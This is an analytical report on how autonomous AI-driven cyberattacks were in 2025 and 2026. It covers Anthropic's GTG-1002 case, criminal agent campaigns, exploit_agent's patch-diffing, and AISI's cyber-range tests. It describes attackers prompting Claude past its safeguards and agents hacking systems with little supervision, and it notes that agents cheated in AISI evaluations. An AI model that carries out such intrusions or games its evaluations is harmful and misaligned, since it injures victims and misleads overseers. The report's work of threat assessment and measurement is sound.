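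### What the 80 to 90% measures

The best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic has described that work in several ways. Its full report refers to "tactical work" and puts the human share at 10 to 20% of total effort. Its summary post says that AI performed 80 to 90% of the campaign. Graham told Congress that the group had automated 80 to 90% of the work that previously required humans, and his written statement applied the figure to the campaign's tasks. These are different quantities, since choosing the victims, for example, is part of a campaign but not of its tactical work.

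Anthropic inferred the figure from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, and has not published a count of the tasks or hours behind it. At the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human could match. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

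This is good evidence that software was carrying out the steps, but weaker evidence of how much the model contributed. An ordinary network scanner also sends many requests per second without making any judgements. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out in comments quoted by CyberScoop that the public still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done.

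Anthropic's timings allow a rough check of the 80 to 90% figure. A ten-minute human review of one hour's AI work would take up a seventh of the total time, and a two-minute review of four hours' work would take up less than 1%. The figure is therefore plausible, and perhaps even low, as the AI's share of the time spent on an attack once it was under way.

The estimate that humans did 10 to 20% of the work is much less convincing for the whole operation. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part and that humans did it. Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own service, so it would not have seen the operators planning the campaign or checking a password by hand, or the work of the teams that later took over the access. The human share was probably larger, but the published evidence is not enough to tell by how much.

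Even an accurate percentage would be a poor measure of how much control humans had. Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Their contributions could be as short as "yes, continue" or a question about whether Claude was sure, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps against the dental wholesaler and its operator makes five decisions, so that the agent has done more than 99% of the work by count. The operator may still have chosen the company, approved the break-in, allowed the use of the contractor's password, authorized access to the payroll and decided which records to keep. Refusing at any of these points could have ended the attack or changed its outcome.

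The percentage is more useful as a guide to how much human labour the attack required. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude, under one human operator, did the work of a ten-person team. That matches the headcount of an OC3 operation, but the system fell short of a HACCA because it needed the operator. Anthropic described the attack in its summary as "executed without substantial human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) labels it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the evidence better.

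### The critics' case and the replies

Many security researchers objected to the lack of technical evidence. Companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other defenders can look for in their own networks, but Anthropic's report had none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. Digitpatrox reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "marketing guff" and that Anthropic had not answered the news site BleepingComputer's requests for technical information.

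Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included rival AI developers. This answers the charge that Anthropic kept the evidence to itself, but it doesn't let independent researchers check the report, and it doesn't help potential victims who weren't given the indicators.

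Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. It used the report to urge security teams to adopt AI, which it sells, and Graham used the case before Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. But Anthropic also disclosed that attackers had used prompts to get around Claude's safeguards. Vineeta Sangaraju of the security company Black Duck questioned in The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* why those safeguards had worked so badly. If Anthropic had written the report purely as promotion, it would have had good reason to leave out both that failure and the invented credentials.

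A day after publishing its summary post, Anthropic corrected the claim that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error made matters worse because speed was part of the evidence for the 80 to 90% figure, although even the corrected rate is too fast for a person at a keyboard.

Other critics accepted the facts but thought them unimpressive. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17% and suggested that either the targets had defended themselves well or the AI-driven approach had serious limitations. Ars Technica asked in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) whether the group would have succeeded more often with traditional methods. Nobody can answer that without knowing how a human team would have done against the same 30 organisations. A low success rate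 also matters less to an attacker when each attempt takes so little of an operator's time.

Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared the advance to Metasploit, a decades-old toolkit of ready-made exploits that was useful to hackers but did not make their attacks much more severe. The comparison fits the individual techniques, but it works less well for the hours between approvals, when Claude chose and ordered steps that a Metasploit user would normally have to choose or script.

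Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in the same article why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. But the 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of its attempts that succeeded. GTG-1002 also had to get around refusals and deal with hallucinations.

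The link to China was another source of doubt, because Anthropic reported high confidence in it without explaining why. Klein and Graham later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. They also said that the operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, since a careful impostor can imitate them. The infrastructure is potentially much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't made it public. MITRE uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus" in its catalogue.

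Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have built something in-house. She speculated that the hackers wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. Graham thought they probably just chose Claude for its coding and agentic abilities.

### What later evidence settled

The broadest doubt, whether models could do this kind of work at all, no longer stands. The Record contrasted the campaign with the Incalmo research, in which models rarely succeeded on their own. But the two cases are more alike than that contrast suggests, because GTG-1002 had also given Claude a framework and a set of tools. Newer models have since succeeded with much less help.

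Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out the attack or coordinated it. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the data to be taken, much as they had in 2025. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

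The 2026 report also includes indicators of compromise for the newer cases, but the 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002 still depends on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that security experts largely applauded the report, although the report gave no overall figures for misuse. It was also less specific about who was responsible for the 2025 campaign, which it called only "suspected state-sponsored".

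Outsiders will probably keep depending on companies for this kind of evidence. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, pointed out that the public knew about the newer cases only because Anthropic had investigated and disclosed them. He warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewarded or required it.

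## How autonomous were criminal attacks in 2026?

Most of the people Anthropic caught using Claude for hacking in the year to March 2026 wanted help building tools, and only a few used it inside a victim's network. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and matches each user's actions to MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. Two-thirds of the users developed malicious software, and about as many disguised files or code to get them past security products. Only 54, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one system to another within a network.

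Four in five of these users had misused Claude Code, the same agent that GTG-1002 used against its victims. Most of them used it much as a software company would, to write programs quickly. So a criminal who uses an agent is not necessarily carrying out an autonomous attack.

Guru and colleagues found 12% less tool-building and 8.6% less phishing in the second six months of the year than in the first. Attackers' steps inside a network became more common, with searches for user accounts up 8.9% and automated data theft up 6.2%. The team also scored each user's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the person's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise, and they chose accounts with enough recorded detail to analyse.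 Because the score includes potential damage, a user could score highly without having harmed anyone.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several of the low-risk users. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because of how its agent linked the stages of an attack, a behaviour with no entry in MITRE's catalogue. The number of techniques is therefore a poor measure of autonomy, and individual attacks provide better evidence.

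### The zero-day reported in May

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent criminals were planning together to use it against many systems at once. The exploit, a script, bypassed two-factor authentication (a second check after the password, often a code sent to a phone) on a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. The criminals would still have needed a valid password for each system.

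Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doubted that the model was its own Gemini. The script had a textbook layout, tutorial-style explanations and a made-up severity score. These traits are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. For the latter, Google relied more on the kind of flaw. A developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the tool's own security rule. Conventional scanners tend to miss such contradictions because they look for crashes and badly handled input, but a model that reads the code can notice them, as can a careful human.

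Google warned the tool's maker, which issued a patch, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. The criminals had also made mistakes that probably interfered with the exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google reported no victims. Anything the model contributed came before any attack began, so this is a case of human attackers using AI.

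### Credential theft in under six hours

In another case from the spring, an attacker used AI for much more than help with code. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated the attacker, who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, the attacker relied on a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for the agents at every stage of a campaign to steal credentials in bulk, from planning it to carrying it out. The whole process took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations or people.

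The agents managed scanning for vulnerable systems, fixed problems as they arose and switched between internet addresses, all without the attacker's help. Because they worked from the victim's cloud, their traffic came from legitimate addresses. Mandiant suspected a financial motive.

The six hours include building the system. A chatbot did much of that work, whereas humans had done it themselves in the 2025 espionage campaign. But the six hours began after the attacker already controlled the cloud systems, and the public account does not attribute that first break-in to the agents. The attacker also decided what to steal. Stealing thousands of passwords is simpler than getting through one well-defended network, because the agents can move on from any system that proves difficult.

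Google also found an exposed server running a framework called "Recon", which held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. It had a dashboard for sorting, checking and managing them in real time. The server also held instruction and memory files for AI agents, so agents probably helped collect the secrets, but the number of secrets does not measure how much they helped.

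### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates that had used Claude in their break-ins. Operators typically gave Claude a broad goal, such as using a particular stolen credential or retrieving data from a set of targets. Claude then examined the systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and kept working until it had finished. In many cases, the operator may not have understood the victim's systems at all.

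Affiliates used more traditional methods for much of the work of getting in. They phoned employees and tricked them into giving access, or sent phishing messages. One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, and an ordinary scanning program to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The credentials from this operation and a similar one led to most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic linked to this affiliate.

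Once the affiliates had a working credential, they moved quickly. In one case, they used a developer's stolen token, a string that works like a password, to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and extracted the data of roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents performed nearly all of the work.

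No published count supports "nearly all", just as none supports the 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002. The damage is better documented. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, although Anthropic does not say how many they copied. They said they could control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

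### People working alone

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password and worked on at least four victims' sites. Agents also extracted about 140,000 records, some containing people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. On one site, the hacktivist tampered with the backups so that restoring them would reinfect it.

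Unlike the criminals in Google's May report, this attacker successfully used a new exploit. The attacker chose victims to serve a political aim, and a human set the tasks. The agents did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked one another's findings, work that would have taken several people in an older campaign.

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 ran two systems with different degrees of human control. In one, the operator wrote a file for each target that set the limits of the attack, and agents then searched for weaknesses and tried them in parallel. In the other, agents tested web applications for several common kinds of flaw without human supervision. The operator had allowed these agents to exploit the flaws they found on live sites during the same run.

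This criminal had earlier attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of data from one victim. The criminal later targeted AI companies. After one method worked against an AI vendor, the criminal's systems repeated it with small changes against roughly 30 companies in about four days. The criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

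### DeepSeek and Hermes Agent

Companies rarely publish a full record of a failed attack. One such record became public because an attack agent started a file server in the wrong folder, exposing its operator's tools, target lists and session logs to the internet. Researchers at Unit 42 published their analysis of these files on 30 July.

The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes one session from May. A Chinese-speaking operator had connected the Chinese model DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a model run commands and work unattended. The operator sent an instruction through the messaging app Telegram, and Unit 42 found no human input after that.

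The agent first downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. It found 84 Langflow systems on the internet. One ran a vulnerable version but lacked a setting the exploit needed. The agent gave up on Langflow and compared other products by how serious their flaws were, how many systems used them and how easy they seemed to exploit. It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, and found more than 25,000 n8n systems in China. It sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and identified three that ran vulnerable versions. The n8n exploit needed a web form that anyone could open. One of the three had forms, but every form required a login. More than 50 further targets had no usable form either, and the agent broke into none of them.

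Unit 42 nevertheless called this "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", and estimated that the agent had done hundreds of hours of human targeting work in minutes. That estimate seems high for a session that examined only about 100 systems closely. The session achieved much less than GTG-1002's 2025 campaign, but it was more autonomous, because the agent chose the products, the victims and the moment to attack. GTG-1002's operators had mostly made those decisions themselves.

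The same operator got further by hand. The operator used a known flaw in NetScaler, a gateway that companies use for remote access, to take data from the memory of devices at three organisations, and searched it for cookies that might allow a login. Unit 42 also reported that the operator had run commands on 11 systems running Marimo, a programming tool, but elsewhere said that it could confirm only three exploited targets in the whole operation. The Hacker News asked the company to explain the conflict.

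Accounts also differ on how many of the more than 460 targets the operator attacked manually. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) counts all of them as manual, while The Hacker News describes both manual and autonomous attempts. Without the split, nobody can compare the agent's success rate with the operator's, but the operator had at least three confirmed break-ins and the agent had none. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that most of the AI attacks his team saw were "not very successful".

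### Attacks on hundreds of organisations

Weeks later, attackers showed that agents could help them compromise hundreds of organisations. In August 2026 someone exploited two flaws in PaperCut, an Australian printer management program. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic across the internet, reported that the attacker had used hundreds of AI agents, combining OpenAI's Codex coding software with a DeepSeek model. According to GreyNoise's figures, reported in NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, the campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker collected credentials from 280 victims and, from 147, secrets belonging to the operating system or the wider network.

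The attacker went from an empty workspace to a first victim in just under four hours. The main campaign then compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. That speed is weak evidence of what the agents contributed, because any program with a working exploit and a list of addresses can attack many machines at once. Their contribution is clearer in the four hours of preparation, when they helped to develop and test the exploits. These figures measure speed and reach, not how many decisions the attacker made.

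In October, Reuters reported a campaign that used CAIRN, an attack framework that anyone can download. The campaign tried more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 of them, for about $5,000. About eleven in twelve attempts failed, which would be a poor result for a human team but may be acceptable to someone who can try another thousand sites. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the wider reach of such campaigns would probably make up for any fall in their success rate.

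Google also saw attackers use CAIRN and PentAGI against a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. One attacker used a customised version of PentAGI from August to early October to look for weaknesses at many Asian organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. The published descriptions of this activity do not include a count of breaches.

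ARTEX was the framework that drew the most official attention. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors, Help Net Security reported. The victims included South Korean financial institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The range of sectors suggests that ARTEX had become a common tool within a few months, but it does not show how many attacks succeeded.

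Google found suspected Chinese spies, as well as financially motivated groups, experimenting with ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and similar frameworks. Both can download the same software, so the choice of tool is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. The frameworks also leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code.

### What exploit_agent did

On 16 November, Google described a system that automated the writing of new exploits, which these frameworks had mostly left to others. Its researchers had found the system, which they called exploit_agent, on a server the operator had left exposed. It connected several AI agents to both commercial models and models running on the operator's own machines.

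Exploit_agent watches popular web applications for security patches. It compares the code before and after each patch to work out which vulnerability the developers fixed, then writes an exploit for the old version and launches it.

Suppose the dental wholesaler's trial server runs a well-known online ordering program whose developers release a patch. Nobody remembers that the server exists, so the contractor does not install the patch. Exploit_agent could infer the flaw from the patch and attack the server, even if no human had published an exploit or a description of the flaw. The DeepSeek agent had depended on exploits that people had already published. Both agents target N-days, so a patched server is safe from this method.

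The exposed server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring a network from the inside, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed webshells that rival attackers had left behind. Records of the victims suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that Google called the operators Russian-speaking because the code contained Russian comments. Google did not name a group or a state. Comments can show what language somebody worked in, but they are easy to fake.

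One of those comments called the system a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still trying it out. The public evidence that it worked is also incomplete. NDTV points out that Google disclosed neither the victims nor their number, and did not establish that the operator got any of the stolen data with an exploit the system wrote. The operator could have taken the data by other means and stored it on the same server. Vanderlee went further in Information Age, describing the case as the first Google had identified in which an attacker used models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it to gain unauthorised access to organisations. Her statement is the best public evidence that exploit_agent succeeded, but it isn't backed by a documented break-in.

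After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days. Most did not work, and Google thought that AI had probably written them. Exploit_agent has the advantage of being able to try its exploits on real systems, but a system that writes and launches exploits automatically can still fail, as the DeepSeek agent did.

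### What "fully autonomous" left out

On 8 September, ten weeks before Google announced exploit_agent, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had not yet observed attackers using "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". By 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) referred to "highly-automated intrusions". In its next quarterly review, in November, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers had fully automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time".

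Google probably changed its assessment. It dated the new finding to the past quarter, so the simplest explanation is that in the autumn it found something it had not seen by early September. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* took the September statement to be about zero-days, in which case exploit_agent would not contradict it, because the system works from patches. But the sentence as Help Net Security quotes it is not limited to zero-days, and the discussion around it concerned attackers who turn public disclosures and patches into exploits, so the broader reading looks more likely.

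The change was narrower than many headlines suggested. Otto wrote that AI had run the whole attack with no human involved, and TechRadar called it the first fully autonomous cyberattack. Google's wording covers three steps: finding a flaw by comparing versions of a program, writing an exploit for it, and launching the exploit. Software made two of the four decisions that make up an attack's autonomy, the method and the moment of exploitation.

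The other two are less clear. A human set up the server, paid for or obtained the models, and probably chose to concentrate on French websites, although nobody has published the instructions that set the targets. The scripts for moving around inside a victim's network were on the server, but that doesn't show whether an agent or a person ran them. There is also no public evidence about who decided what to steal or what to do with it afterwards.

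Google's "first" refers to the first case it had identified, and no company sees every attack. GTG-50020's second system had already attacked live websites without human supervision, in a period that ended in August. The new feature of exploit_agent was that it derived its exploits from patches.

Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within the next three to six months, Infosecurity Magazine reported, which would mean between February and May 2027. It evidently did not think that exploit_agent met that description. Yet Google titled its own summary *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) and used the page to promote its AI security products. This commercial interest is a reason to rely on the precise wording of the findings more than on the title.

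John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, was more restrained in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. He said attackers were mostly still targeting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. That fits the rest of the year's cases. The WordPress exploit was new, but most of the damage came through stolen credentials and unpatched systems.

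### The cases compared

The last column of the table lists only results that investigators or reporters presented as fact and omits the attackers' own boasts.

| Case | Human role | Scale | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day reported in May | Planned the campaign; used AI to develop the exploit | Planned for mass use | No reported victims |
| Six-hour credential theft | Controlled a victim's cloud systems, set the goal and started the agents | Mass scanning from one victim's cloud | Thousands of credentials compromised |
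| ShinyHunters affiliates | Obtained access, set broad goals and pursued ransoms | Many companies and, through them, their customers | Over a terabyte taken from one provider; data of about 200 customers taken through another |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Chose political targets and directed the agents | Parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers | At least four websites breached with a new exploit; about 140,000 records taken |
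| GTG-50020's attacks on AI companies | Chose the industry and the goal; left some testing and exploitation unsupervised | About 30 companies in four days | Keys stolen from one vendor; no access to the unreleased model |
| DeepSeek with Hermes Agent | Sent one instruction in the recovered session; ran other attacks by hand | More than 460 targets, manual and autonomous together | No break-in by the agent; data taken from three organisations by hand |
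| PaperCut campaign | Ran the agents; number of decisions unknown | 48 countries | At least 440 systems compromised at 395 organisations |
| CAIRN campaign | Used a ready-made framework; number of decisions unknown | More than 1,200 websites | About 100 breached |
| ARTEX attacks | Varied between groups | Many sectors since at least August | Victims include South Korean financial institutions; no total |
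| exploit_agent | Built or installed the system and probably chose the targets; no role in writing or launching exploits | French websites; number unknown | Stolen data on the server, with no published link to a particular exploit |

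## How capable are attack agents in controlled tests?

Controlled tests can measure how often an agent fails, because testers build the target, choose the model and can run the same attack repeatedly. Investigators of real attacks seldom have this information. However, testers have to leave out much of what makes a real network easy or hard to attack. Much of the public evidence comes from AISI, which has tested models' hacking ability since 2023.

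### Puzzles, ranges and time horizons

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness planted in a target to retrieve a flag. These challenges are cheap to run and easy to mark, so testers can use dozens of them and compare models over several years. In 2023, the best models could do tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. AISI found that in 2025 they began to complete expert tasks, which typically require at least ten years' experience. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

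Most puzzles test one skill at a time. A puzzle based on the dental wholesaler might require the agent to exploit the gateway or find a password in a configuration file. It would not show whether the agent would think to try that password on the file server.

A cyber range, which is a simulated network, tests whether an agent can chain many steps across several machines. Ranges take months to build, so testers have only a few, and a model's score may depend on the quirks of one network.

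A time horizon summarises a model's results on many tasks in one number. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers time experts on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. The horizon depends heavily on that rate. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI autonomy, put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on software tasks at 6 hours 34 minutes for 50% success, but only 55 minutes for 80%.

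A six-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the agent may finish much sooner or take longer. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

In any of these tests, someone has to check how the agent succeeded. Otherwise, an agent that reaches the flag through a shortcut in the test software would get credit for an attack it never carried out. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

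### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this range and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power the models used brought roughly the same gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau.

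Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The news site gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second to finish soon afterwards, in 2 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

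In May, AISI published further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

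These agents had budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. AISI explains that larger budgets did little to help older models, which often stopped improving early because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, so testers who set a small budget can now mistake an unfinished attack for a failed one.

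The Last Ones is an easy target in other ways. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had network access. The dental wholesaler's systems would fit that description.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models released that year had solved it.

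Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the corporate, management and research systems each have their own directory (the database that controls accounts and permissions), which makes it harder for an intruder in one to reach the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software monitors the individual machines.

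In the Zero Energy network, the agent had to find weaknesses that AISI had not planted, whereas The Last Ones had a solution by design. The agent started on an attacker's computer connected to the network, with no login details. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems, which it had to prove by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

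GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. On RAND's scale of attackers, an amateur has $1,000 to spend on a single operation, enough for almost six runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. That comparison covers only the model's fees. A real attacker would also have to get hold of such a model without its safeguards and find a way into the network.

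The models also succeeded in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. In the 2025 Incalmo research, by contrast, agents used known flaws and relied on human-written programs for most of the technical skill.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of such a streak would be less than 5%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they don't show how many other hardened networks the model could defeat.

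### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

AISI tested the models without the safeguards against cyberattacks that OpenAI builds into the public versions. The range ran automated security software but had no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond to alerts. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well with the simulation. The machines had none of the security updates issued since September 2026.

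A setup error also helped the models. AISI had meant them to break into the network's outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal ones and immediately reach protected services and the servers that control accounts. The results show what the models could do from inside the network, but are much weaker evidence of whether they could have got in from the internet. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting positions.

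The extra access did not make the range trivial. The models still had no credentials, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, presumably with the same advantage. The error may explain part of the Astra models' success, but not their large lead over the older model.

Zero Energy was also harder to attack than many real networks in some respects. AISI's designers included no employees who might fall for a phishing message and no clutter of old systems, such as the dental wholesaler's forgotten trial server. The range was easier in other respects because it was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use to manage logins.

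The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves. He also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. Both judgements seem right, since many companies have weaker controls than Zero Energy, while the best-defended ones have staff monitoring their networks.

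AISI regards the results as a lower limit on the models' ability. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results.

OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for this kind of ability. A model reaches it if it can either find and develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability, although the hardened target was a simulation.

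Evidence on the first route is more mixed. Irregular, a company that evaluates the security abilities of AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

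A model that defeated Zero Energy in every completed run still failed at most of the medium and hard tasks on real systems. One likely reason is that an intruder in a network can choose among many machines and needs only one workable route, whereas a test on a particular product gives it no easier target. An agent can therefore break into a company's network even if it could not break most of the products in it.

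### How fast time horizons are growing

AISI estimates its time horizons from self-contained hacking tasks, not from the ranges. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

In November 2025, AISI calculated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026, it cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. The new figure was for 80% success with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only 16 minutes. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

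Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a faster trend or a single jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy to show where the models would begin to fail. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit.

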